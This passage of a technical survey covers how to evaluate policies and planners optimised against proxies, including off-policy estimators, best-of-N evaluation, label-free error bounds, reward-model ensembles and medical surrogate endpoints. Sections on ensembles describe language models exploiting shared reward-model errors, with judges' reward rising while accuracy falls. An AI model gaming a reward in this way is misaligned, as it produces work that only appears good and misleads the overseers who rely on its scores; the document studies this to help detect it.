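| Clinicians (estimated policy) | 0.67 (0.64 to 0.69) | 0.57 |
| Older value-learning method | −0.52 (−0.70 to 1.11) | 0.65 |
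| Language model's proposals, no critic | −0.11 (−0.37 to 1.41) | 0.58 |
| Best-of-8, no filter | 1.02 (0.82 to 1.20) | 0.68 |
| Best-of-8 with filter | 0.88 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.69 |

Two of the doubly robust estimates, −1.50 for random treatment and 1.02 for best-of-8 without the filter, are impossible. For three of the policies, one method estimates a positive value and the other does not. Pei and colleagues report a low effective sample size for every policy that differs from the clinicians' estimated policy.

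Both methods estimate a higher value for the full system than for the clinicians, with a difference of 0.21 on the doubly robust estimate (95% interval 0.09 to 0.30). But both use the same fitted model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods. Pei and colleagues limited each decision's weight to between 1/20 and 20 to prevent extreme weights. Nearly half of the weights under best-of-8 hit a limit. At a second hospital with 571 patients, the estimated advantage was only 0.06, and the interval included zero.

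Optimising harder against the critic left even less logged evidence for evaluating the policy. When Pei and colleagues let the critic choose the best of all 25 possible treatments instead of the best of eight proposals, 91.8% of the weights hit a limit. The fitted model gave this policy about the same value as best-of-8, so that estimate alone would not have revealed that the evidence was weaker.

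### An improvement that came from severity

With so few effective records, Rhee mainly used *fitted Q evaluation*, an outcome model for sequences of decisions. It predicts the final result of taking an action now and following the new policy afterwards. Pei and colleagues used the same method for the last column of the table.

The stroke policy's reward was based mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), with a penalty if the patient got worse in the first 72 hours. The new policy's estimated value was 0.0101 higher than the doctors', which is only about 6% of the value of a one-point change in disability but was statistically significant (p = 0.0002). In a standard sensitivity analysis, Rhee's approximate calculation showed that an unrecorded variable could explain the result only if it was strongly linked to both treatment and outcome, by a factor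 of about 18.

But the problem was a factor that the hospitals had recorded. Patients who arrive with severe strokes tend to receive more intensive treatment and also to have worse outcomes. Rhee tested whether the evaluation was mistaking this pattern for a treatment effect:

1. Train a model to predict each patient's disability at three months from information available before treatment. This model explained 70% of the variation.
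2. Replace the disability in the reward with the difference between actual and predicted disability, and adjust the early-worsening penalty in the same way.
3. Train and evaluate the policy again.

The estimated improvement fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). In a version that used disability after one year, with 35,744 patients, a similar adjustment reduced the estimated improvement from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

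With a good estimator, the adjustment should not change the estimated differences between policies. A prediction made before treatment is the same whatever treatment follows, so adjusting for it changes every policy's value by the same amount. The large drop therefore suggests that the original estimate included severity as a benefit of the policy. But each reward was used to train a new policy, so part of the drop may be a real difference between policies. The adjusted three-month reward also left out a penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. Neither one-year reward had those terms, so the one-year comparison is better evidence.

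Rhee also compared fitted Q evaluation with the proxy, which here is the values that the policies learned during training. Across about 450 training runs, the proxy's estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. An analyst who evaluates a planner with its own proxy will therefore tend to find a large improvement, whether or not there is one.

Using the same records to choose a policy and to evaluate it causes a similar bias. Li found that fitting the outcome model on separate records made this bias worse. Evaluating each policy only on records not used to choose it reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in eight simulated settings. However, this estimates the value of the procedure that chooses policies, which may differ from the value of the policy the designer finally deploys.

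### Even weights can be wrong

A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but the formula uses only the weights, so a high value doesn't show that the weights are correct. An analyst who gave every record a weight of 1 would get the highest possible effective sample size, but would be estimating the value of the old policy rather than the new plan.

Less obvious versions of this mistake occur when analysts estimate the weights. The preprint *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (Burman, Gamalo and colleagues, 2026) studies how to apply a clinical trial's results to a different patient population. This is the same reweighting problem, with two populations in place of two policies. One way to get the weights is *optimal transport*, which pairs trial patients with patients in the target population so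 that the total difference between them is as small as possible. In practice, analysts add terms that smooth the weights and make them easier to calculate. Burman and colleagues prove that this smoothing generally causes a bias that remains no matter how many patients there are.

For example, suppose half of the patients in a trial are old, compared with 80% in the target population. The correct weights are 1.6 for old patients and 0.4 for young ones, and the effective sample size is 74% of the trial. If smoothing moves both weights halfway towards 1, to 1.3 and 0.7, the effective sample size rises to 92%, but old patients make up only 65% of the reweighted trial. If 40% of old patients and 80% of young patients recover, the true recovery rate in the target population is 48%, while the smoothed weights give 54%. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but leave it centred on 54%.

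Comparing the weighted trial with the target population would catch this error, because correct weights give every patient characteristic the same average in both. Burman and colleagues' method requires this match for a growing list of characteristics, which removes the bias in theory. In their simulations, it had low bias, even in some settings where standard weighting did badly. The check covers only recorded characteristics, and the method also assumes that patients with the same characteristics would have the same average outcome without the treatment in both populations.

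Importance weighting can fail much more often when the old policy's probabilities are unknown and have to be estimated. Li tested this in a benchmark of five data sets with simulated logging, limiting every weight to at most 50. Importance weighting failed in 6.3% of test settings with the exact probabilities and in between 37% and 63% with estimated ones. Doubly robust estimates hardly changed.

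Using estimated probabilities also made effective sample size a poor warning sign. With exact probabilities, it separated reliable from unreliable settings with an AUC of 0.85. With estimated probabilities, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. With a poor probability model it fell to 0.05, meaning that a high effective sample size nearly always went with a worse estimate. Even with exact probabilities, effective sample size was much better at comparing different logs than at comparing candidate policies on the same log, which is what a designer with one log usually has to do.

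### Evaluating best-of-N with one label per prompt

A designer can avoid estimating the old policy's probabilities if the new policy is best-of-N applied to the old one. Suppose a company has a log of prompts, each with one answer from a language model and a label for whether that answer was correct, and wants to know how often best-of-N would pick a correct answer. The preprint *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each answer's rank is enough for importance weighting, so the company doesn't need the probability of each full answer, which many commercial language models do not reveal.

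If there are no ties, the weight is N × u^(N−1), where u is the share of possible answers with a lower proxy score. This is the winner's density from the earlier best-of-N formula. Two answers with the same rank have the same weight, even if the language model is much more likely to produce one of them.

The company can estimate the weight by drawing M more answers to the same prompt and scoring them with the proxy, without any new outcome labels. If the logged answer beats L of these M answers, the estimated weight is

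N × C(L, N − 1) ÷ C(M, N − 1)

where C(L, N − 1) is the number of ways to choose N − 1 answers from L. The ratio is the chance that N − 1 rivals drawn from the pool would all lose. With N = 4 and 10 extra answers, the weight is 4 if the logged answer beats all ten, 1.87 if it beats eight and 0.33 if it beats five. The estimate is correct on average for any pool of at least N − 1 answers, and one pool works for every smaller N.

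Schweisthal and colleagues put these weights into the doubly robust formula, along with an outcome model that predicts the label of each answer in the pool. Their method needs only one labelled answer per prompt, whereas Gui and colleagues used 32 for their proposed cap.

The data still run out quickly as N grows. The average squared weight is N² ÷ (2N − 1), so the effective sample size is a share (2N − 1) ÷ N² of the prompts, or roughly 2/N. This is true for any proxy without ties. For a log of 4,000 prompts:

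| N | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 938 |
| 64 | 124 |
| 256 | 31 |

Estimating the weights from a limited pool reduces these numbers a little further. A good outcome model makes up for some of the loss, because the weights then apply only to its errors. On school maths problems, with three language models and two proxies, importance weighting at N = 256 gave intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as those from doubly robust estimation.

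In a simulation with a deliberately bad outcome model, the estimate from the model alone was off by 0.369 at N = 256, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. The doubly robust intervals contained it 94% of the time, but they were almost nine times as wide as at N = 8 and wider than those from importance weighting.

Choosing the N with the highest estimated value is risky because the estimates for large N are so noisy. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose a rule that takes the noise into account. For each N, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single answer:

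lower bound = estimated improvement − c × s ÷ √n

Here, s is the standard deviation of the estimated improvement across prompts, n is the number of prompts, and c is large enough for all the bounds to hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The rule picks the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if none is positive. For example, if N = 8 has an estimated improvement of 0.04 with a margin of 0.02, and N = 256 has 0.07 with a margin of 0.09, the lower bounds are 0.02 and −0.02, so the rule picks N = 8.

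With a large enough sample, the chosen N is worse than a single answer at most 5% of the time. In a test that paired a strong language model with a poor proxy, the rule made fewer harmful choices than maximising the estimate, and both did much better than always using N = 256.

"Large enough" is a hard condition to meet when failures are rare. Consider the flaw described earlier, which affects 0.1% of answers and always gets the top score. A log of 1,000 prompts may contain no example of it. The standard deviation then doesn't reflect the flaw either, so the interval may look narrow even though about 23% of the answers chosen at N = 256 would be flawed.

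### Bounds for decisions without overlap

Best-of-N can only choose answers that the old policy might have given. Other planners take actions that the old policy never took, and effective sample size doesn't detect this. Suppose the old policy always made the same choice as the new one for 40% of patients, and never did for the other 60%. The weights are then 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, and the effective sample size is 40% of the records, well above the rule of thumb. One warning sign is the average weight, which should be close to 1 but here is 0.4.

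The analyst can still calculate a range for the new policy's value. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the 40% of decisions with overlap have an average outcome of 0.7. Those decisions contribute 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the other 60% contribute between 0 and 0.6, so the value is between 0.28 and 0.88. As in the two-region workspace, the range is as wide as the share of decisions without labels. It may still be enough to show that the new policy meets a fixed standard, such as an average outcome of at least 0.25. But it can't show that the new policy beats the old one. Both get the same 0.28 from the decisions they share, so if all the new policy's other decisions failed, it would do no better than the old one. The designer needs new labels or further assumptions to compare the two.

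Analysts can also treat decisions with very thin overlap as if they had none. If 3% of patients had less than a 1% chance of receiving a treatment, giving them worst-case and best-case outcomes widens the range by 0.03 but removes every weight above 100. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) uses this trade-off to estimate the effect of treatment compared with no treatment. Apart from statistical error, the width of the paper's range is the share of people for whom treatment was nearly certain or nearly ruled out. The method calculates the range for many thresholds and reports the narrowest, with a confidence level that allows for the search. In simulations with thin overlap, these ranges were narrower than ordinary confidence intervals and contained the true effect more often.

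To narrow the range further, the analyst has to assume something about the missing outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that an action's expected outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. For a situation x where the old policy never took the action, every covered situation x′ then sets a limit, and the tightest ones are

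lowest outcome = max over x′ of [μ̂(x′) − L × distance(x, x′)]

highest outcome = min over x′ of [μ̂(x′) + L × distance(x, x′)]

In the example, suppose the expected outcome is 0.7 in every covered situation, each uncovered situation is 0.2 from the nearest covered one, and L is 1. The expected outcome in each uncovered situation is then between 0.5 and 0.9, so the policy's value is between 0.58 and 0.82.

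If the assumption is false, the true value may lie outside this range. If outcomes can change by 3 per unit of distance, the uncovered part could have an average outcome as low as 0.1, and the new policy's value could be 0.34. If the old policy averages 0.5 and the new one 0.34, the narrower range would have led the designer to switch to a worse policy.

Khan and colleagues tested different values of L on a data set for classifying yeast proteins, which they turned into a decision problem with four actions. They resampled the data 10,000 times at each sample size and counted how often the range contained the true value to within 0.01:

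| Assumed L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The ranges don't account for sampling error, so even the last row is well below 100% for small samples. With L = 1, the failures at larger sample sizes occurred because the fitted outcomes changed faster than the assumption allowed, even among covered situations. The method then had no consistent range to calculate, which an analyst would have noticed, and Khan and colleagues counted these cases as misses. With 1,000 records, the method still produced a range 79% of the time, but only about half of those ranges contained the true value.

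The records can therefore show that L is too small, if outcomes change faster than L allows where there is overlap, but not that L is large enough elsewhere. An action may have steady effects in every situation where doctors used it but be dangerous in slightly different ones, which may be why they never used it there. Khan and colleagues suggest calculating the range for several values of L, so that a designer can see how strong an assumption the decision depends on.

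## Estimating the proxy's errors from unlabelled plans

A planner can propose thousands of new plans in minutes, even for situations that the old policy avoided, but these plans have no outcome labels. Several methods combine them with older labelled plans to estimate how often the proxy is wrong. Garg and colleagues proved that all such methods need some assumption about how the two sets differ. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), a preprint, extends this result to predictors that output a set of possible labels, and notes that a better estimate of the input distribution doesn't help.

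Researchers developed these methods for classifiers, so the proxy here predicts whether a plan is good or bad, and its error rate is the share of plans it gets wrong.

### A threshold on confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) in 2022. It has four steps:

1. Run the proxy on held-out labelled plans and record its confidence in each prediction.
2. Measure its accuracy on those plans, for example 80%.
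3. Find the confidence level that 80% of those plans exceed.
4. Run the proxy on the new plans. The share that exceed the same level is the estimated accuracy.

If 65% of the new plans exceed the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 65%. This estimate is right only if the share of plans above the threshold falls by as much as accuracy does, but the confidence values don't have to be correct probabilities.

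In the original tests, the estimate was off by 0.8 points on average for natural variations of ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points when familiar classes contained new kinds of object, such as a breed of dog missing from the training data. A planner's new plans are probably more like the second case.

In later tests, ATC's reliability depended heavily on the model and the data. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve label-free measures in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*. Across 95 sets of artificially corrupted photographs, ATC explained 98% of the variation in one network's accuracy but only 41% in another's. When they used ATC to rank different models on the same unlabelled data, its rank correlation with true accuracy averaged 0.94 on variants of ImageNet but was only 0.11 on a set of tissue slides that may contain tumours.

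The best measure overall also depends on how evenly the predictions are spread across classes. Its rank correlation on the slides was 0.77, but it became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others. This is a problem for planning because the proxy will classify nearly all of the planner's picks as good.

### Agreement between models

When two models disagree about a plan, at least one is wrong, so disagreement gives some information about their errors. Jiang and colleagues found that the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks disagree is often close to their error rate.

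Suppose a designer trains many copies of the proxy from different random starting points, and 90% of them classify each plan in some group as good. Two random copies then disagree about a plan with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If the copies are calibrated, 90% of the plans are good, and a random copy is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 18%. But if only half of the plans are good, the error rate is 50%, while the disagreement rate is still 18%.

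Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the method is circular. The theory guarantees only that the gap between disagreement and error is no larger than the calibration error on the new data. Measuring that calibration error requires labels for the new data, and a designer who had them could measure the proxy's accuracy directly. The alternative is to assume that calibration stays the same. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on small photographs. Calibration got worse as disagreement increased, even on photographs from the original source, and it was worse overall on photographs from a different source.

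Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the circularity to the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal's own results partly support the method. Error rose almost linearly with disagreement, with a constant offset, so more disagreement still meant more error. Calibration doesn't explain this, so it is unclear when the pattern will hold.

Another method assumes a pattern across many models instead of assuming calibration. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) explains that when models' accuracies on new data are plotted against their accuracies on old data, the points often lie close to a straight line, and the agreement rates between pairs of models then lie close to the same line. The designer can fit the line to the agreement rates, which requires no labels, and use it to estimate the proxy's accuracy on the new plans from its accuracy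 on the labelled ones. If the line is new = 0.9 × old − 0.1, a proxy with 80% accuracy on the labelled plans should have 62% accuracy on the new ones.

Lee, Moniri and colleagues proved in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) that this can fail even in a simple type of neural network. Depending on how the models are trained, the relation may not be linear, or the lines for error and disagreement may have the same slope but different intercepts. If the true accuracy line in the example were 10 points lower, the proxy's accuracy would be 52%, and the difference would not show in the unlabelled plans.

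The same objection applies to newer methods for language models. The preprint *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains a confidence score using only whether a model gives the same answer twice. It bounds the score's calibration error by the sum of two terms. The first is how badly the score predicts the model's agreement with itself, which the method can reduce without labels. The second is how far that agreement differs from correctness, which can't be measured without labels because a model that makes the same mistake every time also has perfect agreement.

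### Searching for a rival model

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use disagreement more cautiously. Their method searches for the most damaging alternative that still fits the labelled data:

1. Train a rival model, which they call a critic, to agree with the proxy on the labelled plans and disagree with it on the new ones.
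2. On held-out plans, measure how often the two disagree in each set. The rate on the new plans minus the rate on the labelled ones is the *disagreement discrepancy*.
3. Add the discrepancy to the proxy's error rate on the labelled plans, plus an allowance for sampling error.

The result is an upper bound on the proxy's error rate on the new plans. With n labelled and m new plans, and a permitted failure probability of δ, the allowance is √((n + 4m) × ln(1/δ) ÷ (2nm)). For 1,000 plans of each kind and δ = 1%, the allowance is 10.7 percentage points. If the proxy is wrong about 5% of labelled plans, and the rival disagrees with it about 3% of labelled plans and 25% of new ones, the bound is 5 + (25 − 3) + 10.7 = 37.7%.

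The bound assumes that the discrepancy between the proxy and the truth is no larger than the discrepancy between the proxy and the rival. If any rival were allowed, the bound would usually be uninformative, because a flexible enough rival could agree with the proxy on every labelled plan and disagree with it on every new one. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore only allow rivals that are linear functions of the proxy's internal features or outputs. They argue that if no simple rule that fits the labels implies a high error rate, a low true error rate is more likely than a very complicated truth.

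Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tested the bound again, mostly on images. They also tried an overlap-aware version, which trains another classifier to tell labelled inputs from new ones and gives the rival less credit for disagreeing about new inputs that look like labelled ones. In these results, the rival used only the classifier's outputs:

| Method | Average gap between estimated and true accuracy (points) | Cases where true accuracy was at least the estimate | Average overestimate in the other cases (points) |
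|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 | 28.6% | 8.2 |
| Disagreement discrepancy | 15.3 | 98.9% | 1.7 |
| Overlap-aware version | 11.9 | 93.4% | 2.9 |

ATC was closest on average but usually too optimistic. The original bound was rarely too optimistic, but without the sampling allowance it held in only 68% of cases. The overlap-aware version was tighter, but Mishra and Liu saw little improvement on the sets with low accuracy, where they think overlap was also low.

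The bound held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to give labelled and new inputs similar internal features. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this weakness. If the features barely distinguish the two sets, no rival that uses them can agree with the network on one set and disagree with it on the other, so the discrepancy is small even if the error rate is high.

### When the planner chooses the inputs

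The test inputs in these studies were mostly images, and nobody had selected them for high scores. Rosenfeld and Garg explicitly assume that neither the new inputs nor their true labels were chosen to make the classifier fail. A planner's search for high scores can select plans on which the proxy fails, even though the planner isn't designed to do that.

This can make ATC useless. Suppose the proxy calls every candidate good, with varying confidence, and is right about 80% of them. Labelled plans and candidates come from the same distribution, and the planner picks the candidate with the highest confidence. A random candidate exceeds ATC's threshold with probability 80%, so the pick from N candidates exceeds it with probability 1 − 0.2^N. ATC therefore estimates an accuracy of 96% for N = 2 and 99.8% for N = 4, regardless of how many picks are actually good. If 0.1% of plans have the top-scoring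 flaw described earlier and the planner picks from 1,000 candidates, 63% of its picks are flawed. The true accuracy is then at most 37%, but the estimate is practically 100%.

The disagreement-discrepancy bound tends to fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the proxy rates half of the labelled plans and all of the planner's picks as good. A rival that rates every plan as bad disagrees with the proxy on half of the labelled plans and on all of the picks. The discrepancy is therefore at least 50 percentage points, so the upper bound on the proxy's error rate is at least 50%, even if the proxy is perfect.

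A planner could also make the bound too low. Some planners avoid plans whose encodings are far from the training data, as the graph-based cost did for imagined states. If bad plans and good plans have similar encodings, a rival that uses those encodings can't separate them. The overlap-aware version also assumes that the proxy is no worse on new plans than on labelled ones in the region where both occur, but a search can break this assumption by concentrating on the proxy's errors there.

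### Ensembles under optimisation

Designers can also have the planner itself maximise the average score of several proxies. A plan then has to score well on all of them, which is harder if they make different mistakes.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Models that differed from the start of pretraining gave better protection than models that differed only in their final training. Even so, all members of an ensemble sometimes shared an error, and the language model exploited it. The preprint *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure on school maths problems, with several language models judging the answers. Accuracy improved at first but fell late in training while the judges' combined reward kept rising, as also happened with a single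 judge.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint, explain why more judges may add little. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

This is the same as averaging J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Averaging them reduces the typical error by 18%, compared with 50% for four independent judges. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. But the figure of 1.5 may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all the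 others share.

The expected disagreement between the judges, measured as the variance of their scores around the average, is σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J. As the correlation ρ rises, this disagreement falls while the error of the average grows. If every judge overrates an answer by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases.

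In another experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and up to five judges were used to choose one answer per problem. Averaging all five judges' scores led to a correct choice for 10.0% of the problems, compared with about 3% for random choice and 36.7% for a perfect judge. The average beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overestimated the chosen answers less. No more elaborate way of combining the scores was clearly better at picking answers. The experiment covers only one task and one weak language model.

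### Alarms, labels and guarantees

Disagreement between two models sets a lower limit on their average error rate, even without calibration. If two models give different good-or-bad labels to 30% of the planner's picks, at least one of them is wrong about each of those picks, so their average error rate across all the picks is at least 15%. Agreement sets no upper limit, because both models may be wrong about the same plans.

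A second proxy that the planner does not use can warn of errors in the first. The designer lets the planner optimise the first proxy and checks whether the second proxy's scores stop improving, or whether the two proxies disagree more about the chosen plans than about random candidates. Eisenstein and colleagues found a pattern this check would detect, in which optimising one reward model could fail to raise the score from another trained on the same data. If the second proxy is added to the ensemble that the planner optimises, the search will favour plans that both proxies overrate, and their agreement will no longer be an independent check.

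Disagreement may also help a designer decide which plans to label first, but the evidence is mixed. Kirsch and Gal's results suggest that labelling the plans with the most disagreement would find more errors. However, Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing training examples for a language reward model this way did no better than choosing at random. Finding errors and choosing training examples are different uses, since an example can expose an error without being especially useful for training. Labelling only the plans on which the models disagree would also miss every error they share.

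Afrin and Shihab's attempt at a formal guarantee for an ensemble's picks shows that certification needs much more evidence. Their method estimates how much the ensemble's error varies between answers to the same problem, checks the scores against two outside measures of quality, and bounds the regret from choosing the top-scoring answer. On the maths problems, one of those measures was the answer key. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimated variance of 0.017, so the guarantee ruled out nothing. They calculate that useful precision would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

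## Past trials in which proxy and outcome were both measured

A past trial that measured an intervention's effect on both the proxy and the outcome can show whether the intervention improved both, which unlabelled plans can't show. Medical researchers have long worked with such evidence, because a trial that measures survival can take many years. They often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, an earlier result that stands in for the outcome, such as tumour size. The surrogate endpoint is a proxy, and the treatment corresponds to the plan.

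### A drug that improved the marker and raised mortality

After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die. In the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. The trial first gave each patient a drug to check whether it suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients for whom it did to receive either the drug or a placebo.

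Echt, Liebson and colleagues published the final counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Most of the additional deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

This is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes and a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026, preprint) mentions another example. Lower LDL cholesterol is associated with less heart disease, but some hormone therapies lower LDL cholesterol and cause more heart disease.

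The paradox can occur even when surrogate and outcome are strongly correlated in individual patients. Suppose half of untreated patients have an irregular heartbeat, and that 10% of them die, compared with 2% of the others. Untreated mortality is then 6%. A drug reduces the share with an irregular heartbeat to 10%, which alone would lower mortality to 2.8%. But the drug is also toxic, adding 5 percentage points to everyone's risk, so mortality rises to 7.8%. Patients with an irregular heartbeat are 8 points more likely to die than the others in both the treated and untreated groups, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how mortality differs between the groups.

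In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that rules this out. The *Prentice criterion* requires treatment and outcome to be independent among patients with the same value of the surrogate, so knowing which of them received the drug would not help predict which of them die. The drug in the example fails the criterion, because patients with a regular heartbeat have a 7% risk with the drug and 2% without it. A treatment can fail by affecting the outcome through a route that bypasses the surrogate. The preprint *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) calls this common in practice. Even a treatment that works entirely through the surrogate can fail the criterion if an unrecorded factor affects both surrogate and outcome.

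### The surrogate index

A treatment is less likely to bypass several surrogates than one. Schooling, for example, may raise earnings through mathematical, language and social skills, and a maths test would capture only part of the effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many short-term results into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method uses two samples. The *experimental sample* records who received the treatment and the short-term results, but not the long-term outcome. The *observational sample* records short-term results and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. Both may also include characteristics from before the treatment, such as age. The analyst then

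1. uses the observational sample to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term results and prior characteristics;
2. applies the model to everyone in the experimental sample, which gives each person a predicted outcome, the *surrogate index*;
3. compares the average index of treated and untreated people.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the observational sample, each extra maths point is associated with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

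This estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Among people in the experiment with the same prior characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** The Prentice criterion holds for the surrogates taken together.
- **Comparability.** People with the same surrogates and prior characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both samples, and every combination found in the experiment can also occur in the observational sample.

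Comparability is the assumption that concerns the gap between the label distribution and the planner's distribution, and it has the same two parts as covariate shift. If a treatment raises test scores above any in the observational sample, overlap fails at those scores and the model has to extrapolate. Athey and colleagues note that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it. They also prove that the two samples can't be used to test the three assumptions, apart from overlap, because neither sample records both treatment and long-term outcome for the same person.

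Predictions from surrogates can be wrong even when the surrogate values overlap with those in the earlier data. In one of Athey and colleagues' examples, a company uses clicks on an advert to predict purchases. If its past adverts were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. A clickbait advert can get an ordinary number of clicks without creating any interest, so the prediction is wrong. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate would probably reduce the error.

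The importance of surrogacy and comparability depends on how strongly the treatment changes the surrogates. In an experiment where half of the people are treated, if the treatment barely changes the surrogates, a violation of surrogacy biases the estimate by almost its full size, while a violation of comparability does little harm. If instead an analyst could tell from anyone's surrogates, with 90% certainty, whether that person was treated, Athey and colleagues' formulas imply that a constant direct effect of the treatment biases the estimate by only 0.36 times its size. But if the index can be wrong by up to c because the samples differ, the estimated effect can be wrong by up to 1.6c. A planner that searches hard for a high proxy score tends to pick actions that change the proxy a lot, so its estimates depend heavily on comparability.

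### Nine years of employment from six quarters of data

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group, with nine years of employment records. Over those nine years, the programme raised quarterly employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

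Athey and colleagues set these long-term results aside and tried to recover them from early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. Their observational sample was 13,725 people from the trial's sites in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, with the record of who was treated removed. The table also shows the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the average effect so far will last:

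| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year effect. Athey and colleagues report a standard error 35% smaller than the full trial's, though the drop in their rounded figures, from 1.2 points to 0.6, is larger. The standard error falls because the index replaces each person's actual employment with a prediction, which removes variation that the surrogates can't explain. But a standard error measures only sampling error. With one quarter of data, the index had a standard error of just 0.3 points but was off by more than 5 points.

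A designer with a new programme could not have known that six quarters would be enough, because that number comes from comparing the estimates with the nine-year result. The first six quarters are also part of the 36-quarter average that the index predicts, so the surrogate overlaps with the outcome.

Athey and colleagues then used the data they had set aside to check the assumptions. Surrogacy passed with six quarters of surrogates. Treated people's employment was 0.4 points higher than that of untreated people with the same surrogates, well within the standard error of 0.8. Comparability failed, because employment in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than among similar people elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.4. The estimate was still accurate, possibly because a shortfall equal for treated and untreated people cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. A difference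 between the samples biases the estimate only if it varies with the surrogates, which this test did not measure.

If the analyst drops the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. Dropping the comparability assumption gives a range of −7.6 to 19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so the early data could not have shown that the programme helped unless the analyst made both assumptions.

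### Nine trials with known long-term results

One successful prediction is weak evidence for a method. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports a similar test on nine randomised trials in development economics. The interventions included cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming, and the long-term outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years later. For each trial, the paper uses a surrogate index to estimate the effect without the long-term outcome, then compares the estimate with the real effect.

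Bernard and colleagues tried ten versions of the surrogate index, and on average each underestimated the effect by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome. The average true effect was 0.105, so the index missed about half of it. It missed more when the true effect was large. In the version they studied most closely, the expected estimate for an intervention with a true effect of 0.3 would be about 0.09. Standard errors were 52% as large as those from the full trials, so an analyst using the index would have been more confident in a less accurate estimate.

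Bernard and colleagues attribute the bias partly to missing surrogates. For example, a cash transfer may help children finish school by improving their social skills, which an index built from test scores would miss. They found no sign that the bias was smaller when the model predicted outcomes more accurately in the observational sample, so a good fit there does not ensure that the estimated effect is right. They found some evidence that the bias was smaller for simpler interventions.

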